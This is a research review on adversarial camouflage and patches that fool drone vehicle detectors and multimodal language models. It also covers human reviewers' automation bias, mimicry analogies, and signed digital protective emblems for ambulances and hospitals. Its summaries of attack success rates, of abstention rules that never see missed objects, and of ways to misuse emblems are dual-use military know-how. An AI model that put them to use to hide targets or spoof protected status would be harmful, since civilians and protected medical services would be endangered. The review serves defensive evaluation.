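Simulators let researchers photograph the same car thousands of times with and without camouflage. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) covered most of a simulated car's body with a pattern and viewed it every two degrees around a full circle from eight camera angles, which gave about 1,440 views at each distance. They designed the pattern to fool the detector YOLOv3, then tested it on five others. The table gives each detector's average precision at 10 metres.

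| Detector | Unpainted car | Camouflaged car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| YOLOX | 95.3% | 22.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 14.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7% | 28.1% |
| DETR | 97.6% | 6.3% |
| PVT | 90.4% | 28.3% |

The comparison with the unpainted car is essential because detectors can fail even without camouflage. With the camera 60 degrees above the horizontal, YOLOv3 scored 0% on the camouflaged car but only 45.3% on the unpainted one. The result at 20 degrees is much stronger evidence of the camouflage's effect, since the score fell from 99.8% on the unpainted car to 0% on the camouflaged one.

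The pattern also worked in simulated fog, rain and darkness, and at every distance from 5 to 15 metres. A surveillance drone would normally be much further away. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated distances of 5 to 40 metres and counted a success whenever a detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%. Their pattern succeeded in 77% of cases against the four detectors used to prepare it, and in about 80% against other detectors.

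### Model cars

A 1:18 model car can stand in for a real one because, photographed from one metre, it fills as much of the picture as a full-size car does from 18 metres. But the shine of real bodywork, haze in the air and the shaking of a drone don't scale down in the same way.

Liu and colleagues put their camouflage on a 1:18 scale model and photographed it from various angles and distances. Confidence fell below 50% in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the group of detectors. These rates were about 10 percentage points lower than in the simulator. They don't say how many photographs they took. They show the unpainted model's scores for selected photographs but give no overall failure rate for it, so the pattern may not have caused all the failures. Liang and colleagues also tried their pattern on 1:24 scale models from three camera angles and three distances, and it worked less well than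 in simulation.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports a much smaller trial. The researchers projected camouflage onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and ran 15 images through one detector, which missed every vehicle. When they projected the original vehicles instead, the detector's confidence was nearly the same as for the original photographs, so the projection itself did not cause the misses.

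But a vehicle counted as detected only if the detector was at least 94.8% confident for the aerial images, or 80.6% for the others. Some camouflaged vehicles that counted as missed may have scored as high as 55% or 71%, which would have counted as detections under the 50% threshold that Liu and colleagues used.

Shrestha and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They put printed decals on two die-cast cars and took 24 pairs of photographs from almost directly overhead, each pair showing a car with and without the decal. In all 21 pairs where the simulated height was within the range of their computer tests, the detector found the car both with and without the decal.

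With no successes in 21 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 13.3%. The rate in the simulation was 12.1%, and if the model cars had the same true rate, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes. These figures overstate the evidence because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions under different lighting. Counting each position as one attempt raises the upper limit to about 35%. The only success came from another pair, taken at a simulated height below the range of the computer tests, where confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.36.

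The bound applies only to these decals on these model cars. It is not a general limit on what printable colours can achieve, and Shrestha and colleagues ask readers not to cite it for full-size vehicles outdoors. It is also consistent with the findings of Liu and colleagues, whose pattern covered the body of the car, who photographed it from the side as well as from above, and who simulated some much shorter distances. Their trial is closer to the case of an enemy with time to repaint a whole truck, while the decal trial is closer to that of an enemy with a single printed sheet.

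### Full-size cars filmed from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches with three real cars. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One type of patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car.

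They ran the videos through one detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on aerial photographs. Its average precision on ordinary test images was only 50%. The detector gives each candidate box a score for whether it contains an object. The table shows the average score with the patch as a percentage of the average without it, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Car and place | Roof patch, moving | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Strips, parked in sun |
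| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey, street | 34.3% | 25.1% | 25.5% | 42.9% |
| White, street | 28.6% | 28.5% | 19.7% | 74.8% |
| Grey, car park | – | 50.9% | – | – |
| White, car park | – | 74.6% | – | – |
| Blue, car park | – | – | 20.8% | – |

The roof patch was slightly less effective when the grey car was moving, but motion made little difference for the white car. The two cars parked in the sun were harder to hide from a height of 60 metres than from 40, but the location and camera also changed. The blue car had a lower score than the others even without a patch.

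These averages don't show how often the detector missed a car. Suppose a score falls from 0.9 to an average of 0.45, and the system ignores anything below 0.5. If the score stays near 0.45, the system misses the car in every frame. If it alternates between 0.9 and 0, the system misses the car in half the frames.

The videos provide less evidence than their frame count suggests. The 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without amount to just under five minutes of footage at 25 frames per second, all showing the same three cars.

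*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) almost certainly describes the same full-size trial as Du and colleagues, rather than a second one. The printed patches were filmed from the same two heights, and all 11 ratios and the total numbers of frames are identical to the 2021 figures. The caption of Woo and Lee's table of physical results also cites Du and colleagues.

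Woo and Lee ran their own digital tests, pasting patches into photographs of the street. They included a useful control, patches of the same size with random patterns. They measured the detector's average precision, which was 56.2% with no patch, and the average fall in its score for each car.

| Placement | Precision, designed pattern | Precision, random pattern | Fall in score, designed pattern | Fall in score, random pattern |
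| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the roof | 6.0% | 20.0% | 72.6% | 29.1% |
| Strips around the car | 7.5% | 27.3% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
| Strips on two sides only | 10.9% | 39.7% | 67.4% | 15.7% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the designed patterns cause most of the damage, rather than the presence of a patch. The drops in score support this, but the precision figures are less clear. A random patch on the roof lowered precision by 36 percentage points and a designed one by 50, so covering part of the roof could account for about 70% of the loss.

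Nobody filmed a random pattern on the real cars, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the digital tests by Du and colleagues, random patches in the car park lowered the score by 51% on average. The printed patch lowered the white car's score there by only 25%, and a plain sheet of coloured paper might have done as much.

Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem with detectors in their simulations. With printable colours, their decal made four detectors miss 2.9% to 5.3% of the vehicles they had found without it, but an ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%. On a simulated box truck, almost any object on the roof helped a segmentation model recognise more of the vehicle, and even a grey square did so in 96% of views.

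Strips around the car lowered the score most in digital tests, but the roof patch worked better in physical ones. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on exact placement and can be hidden by other objects, while a roof patch moves with the car. They didn't test this explanation, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose a defence based on digital results alone.

### Missed objects never reach the abstention rule

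A detector scores many candidate boxes and discards those below a threshold, often 0.5. The system can accept or reject labels only for the remaining boxes. Some networks calculate the box and the label together, but the system still cannot abstain on a discarded box.

Suppose 100 military trucks pass the drone and camouflage hides 70 of them. Of the other 30, the system labels 24, one of them wrongly, and abstains on 6. Its reported coverage is 80% (24 of 30) and its selective risk is about 4% (1 of 24), although it has labelled only 24 of the 100 trucks.

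Hiding protected vehicles could be even more dangerous. If the detector misses an ambulance parked beside a fuel truck, the system may report that nothing protected is nearby. A rule to hold fire when the classification is uncertain doesn't help, because the system doesn't estimate uncertainty for objects it hasn't detected.

A designer could keep some of these cases by adding a second, lower threshold. Boxes that score above 0.5 would go to the classifier as usual, and those between 0.2 and 0.5 would go to review. If a patch cuts a car's average score from 0.9 to a quarter of that, about 0.23, the reviewer would probably see the car in some frames. The reviewer would also see every shed and rock that scored in that range, and none of these trials measured how many there would be.

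Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector doesn't recognise the vehicle as a car with enough confidence. Their totals don't separate cases where the detector found nothing from cases where it confidently labelled the car as something else. An abstention rule can't catch either, but only the second could lead to a false "protected" label. The detector in the full-size trial looked only for cars, so it couldn't have labelled one as something else.

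Of these trials, only the one with the turtle and the baseball measured how often the system gave the label an attacker had chosen, and none measured how often a system abstained. To measure both, a trial would need to count separately the photographs in which the system missed the object, labelled it correctly, labelled it wrongly or abstained, and report how many of the wrong labels were "protected".

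None of these trials included a decoy, but a trial that did would need the same count. An inflatable tank works only if the detector finds it, so unlike a hidden truck, it reaches the abstention rule. A crude decoy might get a low confidence score and go to review, but a good one should get the same confident label as a real tank.

### Checks that might find a hidden vehicle

The simplest defence is to filter the image before detection. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* tested two common filters on digitally edited photographs. Camouflage reduced one detector's average precision from 85.6% to 15.0%. Removing noise raised it to 29.8%, and smoothing to 21.4%. Such filters are better suited to faint pixel changes than to a new coat of paint. The results also don't show how much the filters would harm detection of ordinary vehicles.

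Running a second program on the same picture may not help much either. In the same study, multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images, were correct 96% of the time when judging whether ordinary aerial photographs contained a vehicle. When the vehicles were camouflaged, the models' accuracy fell to about 11%, even though the researchers had designed the camouflage against other models. Liu and colleagues designed one pattern to defeat both a detector and a segmentation model. In simulation, the detector's average precision fell from 93.8% to 46.6%, and the overlap between the segmentation model's outline of the car and the true outline fell from 83.8% to 37.9%.

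There is more support for looking from another angle. Liang and colleagues also tested a camouflage pattern from 2022 and found that YOLOv3's average precision was 3.3% from 60 degrees above the horizontal but 93.4% at ground level, where parts such as the tyres remained visible. A drone that flew lower or used a ground camera would probably have detected that car. The gap was much smaller for their own newer pattern, with 0% from high up and 12.5% at ground level. Flat decals seem easier to defeat this way, since the one that Shrestha and colleagues tested never worked in steeply slanted views. Neither study combined several views into one decision, so the benefit of doing so is untested.

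In video shot at 25 frames per second, a detector that finds a camouflaged car in only one frame in ten still finds it two or three times a second. A tracking program could link these detections and send the object to review, although a program that needs so few detections would also track many false alarms. Woo and Lee recommend checking whether detections stay consistent over time, but they didn't test this. They also cite PapMOT, a 2024 printed-patch attack that disrupts both detection and tracking, so an enemy may be able to plan for this defence.

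None of these trials used an infrared camera or radar. A printed pattern that misleads a colour camera may not hide a warm engine from infrared or a metal body from radar, so adding these sensors is a promising defence to test, though an enemy could add coverings against them too. An ambulance also has a warm engine and a metal body, so a second sensor that reveals a hidden vehicle may not help much in determining whether it is protected. That uncertainty would be a reason for the system to abstain until someone could check what the vehicle was.

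## Experiments on human and animal observers facing disguise

When a classifier abstains on whether a van is a real medical vehicle, the person who must decide is often watching the same video. Nobody appears to have tested how well reviewers tell real ones from fakes, so the evidence comes from related experiments. In some, people search for rare or camouflaged objects, or make decisions with an AI system's advice. In others, predators meet harmless animals that look like harmful ones.

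### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well an observer can tell two classes apart from how much evidence the observer requires before choosing one. Suppose a numerical score represents how suspicious each van seems to a reviewer. Real ambulances average 0 and disguised trucks average 2.56, both with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2.56 is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer calls a van military if its score is above a cut-off, known as the criterion.

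| Criterion | Disguised trucks called military | Ambulances called military |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
| 2.08 | 68% | 2% |
| 2.51 | 52% | 0.6% |

The first row describes the reviewer from earlier sections, who is right nine times in ten. The other rows describe reviewers who are equally perceptive but require more evidence. How much evidence a reviewer requires can determine whether review is worthwhile. Under the decision model, the reviewer in the first row was not worth using at a disguise rate of 30%, but the one in the last row just about would be.

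If the disguise is perfect, the two averages are the same and sensitivity is zero. A reviewer who catches 90% of the trucks will then also call 90% of the ambulances military.

### Rare targets

Disguised trucks may make up only a small share of the vans that reviewers see, and people often miss rare things. Breast screening is a well-known example, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

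In a typical laboratory test, people look for a target, such as a T among Ls or a forbidden object in a picture of a bag, while experimenters vary how often a target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this change alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates at work as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

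Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with targets on 1% to 30% of trials and searches with targets on 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

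The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people who sort objects one at a time can shift the other way, counting more borderline objects as members of a category as it becomes rarer. Reviewing a van is more like sorting than searching, since the van is already in the middle of the picture, and reviewers may seldom learn what was inside. If disguises became rare, reviewers might therefore start to mistake ordinary ambulances for disguised vehicles.

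Improving detection of rare targets can also increase false alarms, which for a van reviewer means classifying real ambulances as military. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

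Inattention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If that also holds for reviewers, shorter shifts might help more than stricter instructions.

An enemy who floods reviewers with harmless vans also lowers the share of disguised trucks among the vans that might need review. In the earlier example, 600 decoys reduce that share from 10% to about 6%. This change is small compared with those in these experiments, so the lost reviewing time would probably matter more.

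### Learning to find camouflage

People get better at finding camouflaged objects with practice. Hess, Wismer and colleagues (2016), in *On the Hunt*, distorted a small patch of a forest photograph and asked people to find it. Speed and accuracy generally improved with practice, and seeing the target beforehand made little difference. Branch, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, trained people with no professional experience to say whether a scene contained a hidden object. The trainees could also locate the object better than chance after seeing the scene for only 50 milliseconds.

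Disruptive patterns, which break up an object's outline, worked best as camouflage in four touch-screen experiments that Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013) reported in *Defeating Crypsis*. *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* found that people form a mental image of the crab they are looking for and have to form a new one when the next crab looks different. An enemy could exploit this by painting each truck differently.

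These targets all differ from their surroundings in ways that observers can learn to see with practice. Reviewers of medical vehicles would need to practice on real disguises whose status someone had checked.

### Advice from a machine

When a classifier abstains because its confidence is too low, a reviewer may still see its highest-scoring label. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the most relevant experiment on such advice, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. People had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

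People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and these participants needed help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

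Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. On easier trials, where people could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the others, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Training may explain the gap, but the study can't separate its effect from other differences between the groups.

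Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice. Some of the "rejections" may therefore come from people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

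Time pressure seems to increase reliance on advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), while advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29.

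Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. The average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but there were too few cases to tell whether time pressure made the mistakes worse. Across all the images, people moved closer to the AI's estimate when rushed. A queue of vans might affect reviewers differently from a countdown, because they could choose which vans to check quickly.

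AI advice can also discourage reviewers from abstaining, which matters when the law requires an attacker to hold back in case of doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered hard questions about details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong.

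In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. A later experiment paid participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. With these incentives, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people without it. These participants had little evidence to check the advice against, whereas a reviewer with a video has more, so the effect on reviewers may be weaker.

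### Telling people that the system has abstained

Most simulations of selective classifiers assume that people decide as they would have done without the classifier. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal, using 80 photographs on which a classifier had abstained. Some photographs came with a note that the classifier had abstained, some with the label it would have given, some with both and some with neither.

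Without the note or the label, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people concentrated harder when they knew that a picture was difficult. Showing the label lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Abstention had a less welcome effect in a medical experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). In the experiment, 259 clinicians treated simulated patients who had trouble breathing and could have any combination of three illnesses. An AI system gave a score for each illness. For one group, it withheld the scores that were wrong, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table shows the results for the illnesses on which the AI was wrong or would have abstained.

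| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that it had abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the illness, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores for other illnesses may also have drawn their attention away from the missing one. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed few extra treatments, but they also differed from the others in age and training.

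A drone's display could create the same problem. If it labels three vehicles in a convoy "military" and leaves the fourth blank, a reviewer might assume that the fourth is harmless or that it is like the rest. Either guess would affect the decision, even though the reviewer has no new evidence about that vehicle.

Showing several possible answers is a compromise between giving a label and giving none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right, but only by 5 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. Showing two answers would help little with the van, because they would always be "military" and "protected".

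Abstaining on some cases can also change how people treat advice on later ones. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with help from an AI system. For some people, the system withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Among people who considered themselves expert, those who had experienced abstentions found the work less tiring and later accepted 53% of the system's advice, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower after abstentions, but the difference could have been due to chance.

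The advice in that experiment was always sound, so accepting it more often did no harm. In war, reviewers who trusted the system more because it sometimes abstained might also trust a confident "protected" label on a disguised truck.

### Predators and mimics

Many harmless hoverflies look like wasps, and predators that have learned to avoid wasps tend to avoid these hoverflies too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, with the wasp as the model and the hoverfly as the mimic. In the wartime analogy, a real ambulance is the model, because attacking it is the serious mistake, and a truck disguised as an ambulance is the mimic.

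Mimics can endanger the species they imitate. *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* tested lizards that had learned to avoid a well-defended ant. After eating harmless mimics from neighbouring bowls, the lizards started eating the defended ants again, sometimes one or two in quick succession. Similarly, soldiers who keep finding ammunition in vehicles marked with red crosses might stop sparing real ambulances.

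Other experiments have found that predators attack models more often as mimics become more common. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* faults these experiments for keeping the total number of prey fixed, so that adding mimics meant removing models. In the paper's simulation, protection depended on the number of models rather than the ratio of mimics to models, and mimics often did models no harm. This result does not carry over to the decision model for vans, in which the best choice depends on the disguise rate, however many ambulances there are.

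A predator can also look for better evidence. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, put out 4,800 mealworms to test whether birds stop relying on appearance and start tasting prey when warning colours become unreliable. As the title indicates, the signal's reliability affected whether birds tasted and rejected the prey. Tasting is more like stopping a van to look inside than like watching the video again.

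The harm a mistake would cause also affects how cautious a predator is. *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* describes captive birds that reacted badly to a distasteful butterfly and then ate fewer of its mimics, and slightly fewer butterflies that did not resemble it. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* discusses a related hypothesis, that crude mimics can survive when attacking the species they imitate is very harmful, because predators won't take the risk.

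The same reasoning applies to an army that takes great care to spare ambulances. If the decision model's penalty for attacking an ambulance rises from 100 to 1,000, an army without review should spare marked vans until about 99% of them are military, instead of 91%. A reviewer who was correspondingly strict about judging a van to be military would let cruder disguises through.

The analogy between animal mimicry and military disguise has limits. Predators avoid wasps to spare themselves a sting, but an unarmed ambulance can't hurt its attacker, so its protection depends on law and conscience. A drone crew that spares a truck may never learn what it was, whereas a lizard that eats a mimic finds out at once that it was harmless. An army can also repaint its trucks overnight, while evolution usually takes generations to change the number of mimics. Because mimics don't intend to deceive and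 face no courts, these experiments can't show whether punishing perfidy would lower the disguise rate.

### When a reviewer repeats the classifier's error

People and classifiers often find the same pictures difficult. In a study by Bondi and colleagues, people who were not shown the classifier's label were right on 66% of the photographs it labelled correctly, but on only 51% of those it got wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve. When people saw the wrong label and were not told that the classifier had abstained, they were right only 42% of the time.

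Reviewers can therefore do much better in tests on ordinary footage than they will on cases where the classifier abstains. Individual volunteers who had labelled a broader set of the wildlife photographs were right about 96% of the time, although they were not the people in the experiment. In the first section's example, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time caused attacks on 15 of 150 protected objects. A reviewer who was right 62% of the time, as people were in the best of Bondi's conditions, would cause attacks on 57.

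Hiding the classifier's label until the reviewer has decided would remove one source of error. That should help most when the enemy has fooled only the classifier, as with the plastic turtle. Against a convincing disguise, the reviewer needs information that the classifier lacks, such as a medic's radio message about a borrowed delivery van.

To check which cases benefit from review, an army could give reviewers past cases where the classifier abstained and the true answer was later learned, without showing them the classifier's label. The test should let reviewers answer "I don't know" and count errors on ambulances and trucks separately. If reviewers do no better than guessing on some kinds of van, more reviewers won't solve the problem, and the army should send those cases to another sensor or to someone who can inspect the vehicle.

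## Prototypes for checking protected status by means other than appearance

Nobody can stop and inspect every van on a road near the front, so a drone needs other evidence of protected status, preferably evidence that an enemy can't easily copy. Anyone who has seen a red cross can paint one, and a good copy works as well as the original. A marker is useful only if real ambulances carry it much more often than disguised trucks do.

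Armed forces recognise their own aircraft, ships and vehicles by radio, using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The sender and receiver are on the same side, so they can share secret codes. An enemy ambulance can't share a secret with the drone's army, because either side could then use it to disguise its own trucks as ambulances.

Digital signatures avoid this problem. The ambulance service keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. An enemy could still record a signed message and play it back from a truck, so the message has to include something that changes, such as the time and place or a random number the drone has just sent.

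### An emblem for several kinds of sensor

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, propose a marker that weapons could read by radar and radio as well as by camera. Their article shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, that are hard to tell apart except by the medics' small emblems. Colour doesn't help if the weapon has only an infrared sensor, as Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*.

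For a hospital, the proposed check has five steps:

1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal with its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon picks up the signal and uses GPS to work out its own position relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is authentic.
4. It sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
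5. If the right reply arrives, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

Combining signals lets the weapon detect them at long and short range, and provides some backup in bad weather. A missile could receive the first signal up to 30 seconds before impact. Hinck and colleagues suggest passing the decision to a person if the missile can't reach the database, which amounts to abstaining.

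The scheme suits vans less well because a moving vehicle has no fixed position to register, and a powerful transmitter would let anyone track it. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend short-range tags for medical vehicles, so a drone would have to come fairly close to check one.

They also suggest tagging all handheld weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This would cover people who carry no emblem, but it would be much easier to cheat. A soldier would only have to remove the tag, whereas faking a medical marker requires a stolen or dishonestly issued key.

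For people who transmit no signal, the design relies on machine learning. A network would combine ordinary and infrared video and use posture, injuries and body temperature to distinguish fighters from people who are wounded or surrendering. Hinck and colleagues describe the training data they would want, including footage from real wars, films and video games, but neither the proposal nor their earlier preprint, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), reports any recognition tests. The proposal therefore provides no evidence of how often such a network would be right, with or without an enemy trying to fool it.

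Other developers have worked on recognising the existing emblems. Riotact (2023) describes military vision software that can detect red crosses, red crescents and raised hands. But even a system that detects every red cross doesn't identify who painted it, and Hinck and colleagues warn that soldiers could learn to adopt whatever posture a network classifies as surrender.

The main safeguard against misuse is a digital certificate, a signed statement from a trusted organisation that a marker is genuine. The organisation can revoke one certificate, or all the certificates of a side that abuses them. Certificates usually take up one or two kilobytes and a simple radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to compress the certificates.

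Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that a machine-readable emblem could be more tempting to misuse than a painted one. A false signal might stop an attack automatically, and even a pause for human review could give the target time to destroy the weapon. The attacking army might never learn it was deceived, since a drone with limited communications may not report the targets it spared.

### How a signed marker is issued, read and revoked

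The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked since 2020 on a related project, a digital emblem that would mark computer systems such as a hospital's servers. In 2022, the ICRC described three options: a special label in a domain name, a marker in an IP address, and a signed emblem called ADEM. After consulting governments and technical experts, it chose ADEM, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

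The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on standards for such emblems. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, set out the draft requirements. A signed emblem that met them could work like this:

1. **Authorisation.** A government or other competent authority confirms that a hospital may use the emblem and signs a certificate for the hospital's public key.
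2. **Issue.** The hospital signs an emblem that names the protected server and the type of protection, and publishes it in the records for the server's domain name.
3. **Reading.** Before attacking a server, a military unit looks up those records. It checks both signatures, any expiry dates and whether the emblem was issued for that particular server.
4. **Revocation.** If someone steals the hospital's key or the hospital loses its authorisation, the authority publishes a signed cancellation. It can also issue certificates that expire quickly and refuse to renew them.

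Theft of a hospital's private key is a realistic concern. Seydtaghia, in *ICRC launches a digital emblem*, recalls that hackers broke into ICRC servers holding data on more than 515,000 people. A thief could use the key to produce signatures that pass every check, and a drone that had lost its connection would not receive notice that the key had been cancelled. Certificates that last one day would limit the damage, but a real hospital that lost its connection for two days would have no valid emblem.

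The draft also requires checks to be undetectable. Otherwise, a military site could display an emblem and treat every check as a warning of attack. The requirement conflicts with the design by Hinck and colleagues, in which the weapon sends a signal and waits for a reply. A van could instead broadcast its signed time and position, which a drone could check without transmitting, but anyone hunting for ambulances could also use the broadcast to find the van.

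Fainchtein and colleagues accept that an emblem can attract attacks, so they want hospitals to be able to remove one without leaving a trace. A missing emblem could therefore mean that a hospital judged it too dangerous to display.

The two proposals also differ on who should be in charge. Hinck and colleagues favour a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC. The IETF draft rules out a central authority for emblems under the law of war, so each side would authorise its own medical services. An army's drone would then often rely on a certificate that the enemy had signed. The signature would stop outsiders from forging the emblem, but a government could still issue certificates to its own ammunition trucks.

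A signed emblem would at least leave better evidence of misuse than a painted one. If investigators found ammunition in a truck with a signed emblem, they could trace the emblem to a particular key and ask who had used it. The deceived army might then reject every certificate from the same authority. The enemy's real ambulances would still be legally protected, but they would lose their best evidence of that protection.

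The digital emblem was still in testing in late 2026. The ICRC launched the project's second phase on 9 July with partners including Switzerland and Microsoft, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in *Digitales Rotes Kreuz* that the first prototype came partly from the university ETH Zurich, and that nobody had decided who would confirm an organisation's humanitarian character. The next steps include trying to detect and verify the emblem in real conditions, according to ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026). In November, the ICRC presented the project at an internet conference in China, according to its *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

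The technical standards are also unfinished. The charter in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the working group to complete the requirements and a general architecture before the protocol for finding and checking emblems. The requirements were still a draft in July 2026. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) offers a prototype and security proofs for a digital emblem, but the proofs are about the exchange of messages and can't show what a hospital or van is being used for.

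These prototypes do not yet give a drone a way to check whether a van is protected. The IETF's initial scope requires a domain name, and few vans have one. The draft mentions a possible extension in which a short-range chip would mark the object it is attached to. Unless the chip were hard to remove, a crew could move it from an ambulance to an unprotected truck.

### Location lists and transponder codes

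Armed forces already keep lists of places they must not attack. A list doesn't depend on painted markings or good weather, but people have to consult it and keep it up to date. Devitt and colleagues describe attacks on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their positions and were on no-strike lists, but attackers still mistook them for military targets. The attackers decided on many of these strikes at short notice, when people are most likely to miss checking the list.

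An army that wants to destroy hospitals can also use a list of their coordinates, whether stolen or shared, to find them. Devitt and colleagues cite reporting that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities intentionally, and better information about protected status would not prevent such attacks.

Old entries cause a different kind of error. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites reports that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, which still labelled the school a military site although it had long been in civilian use. The role of AI in the strike, if any, is not established.

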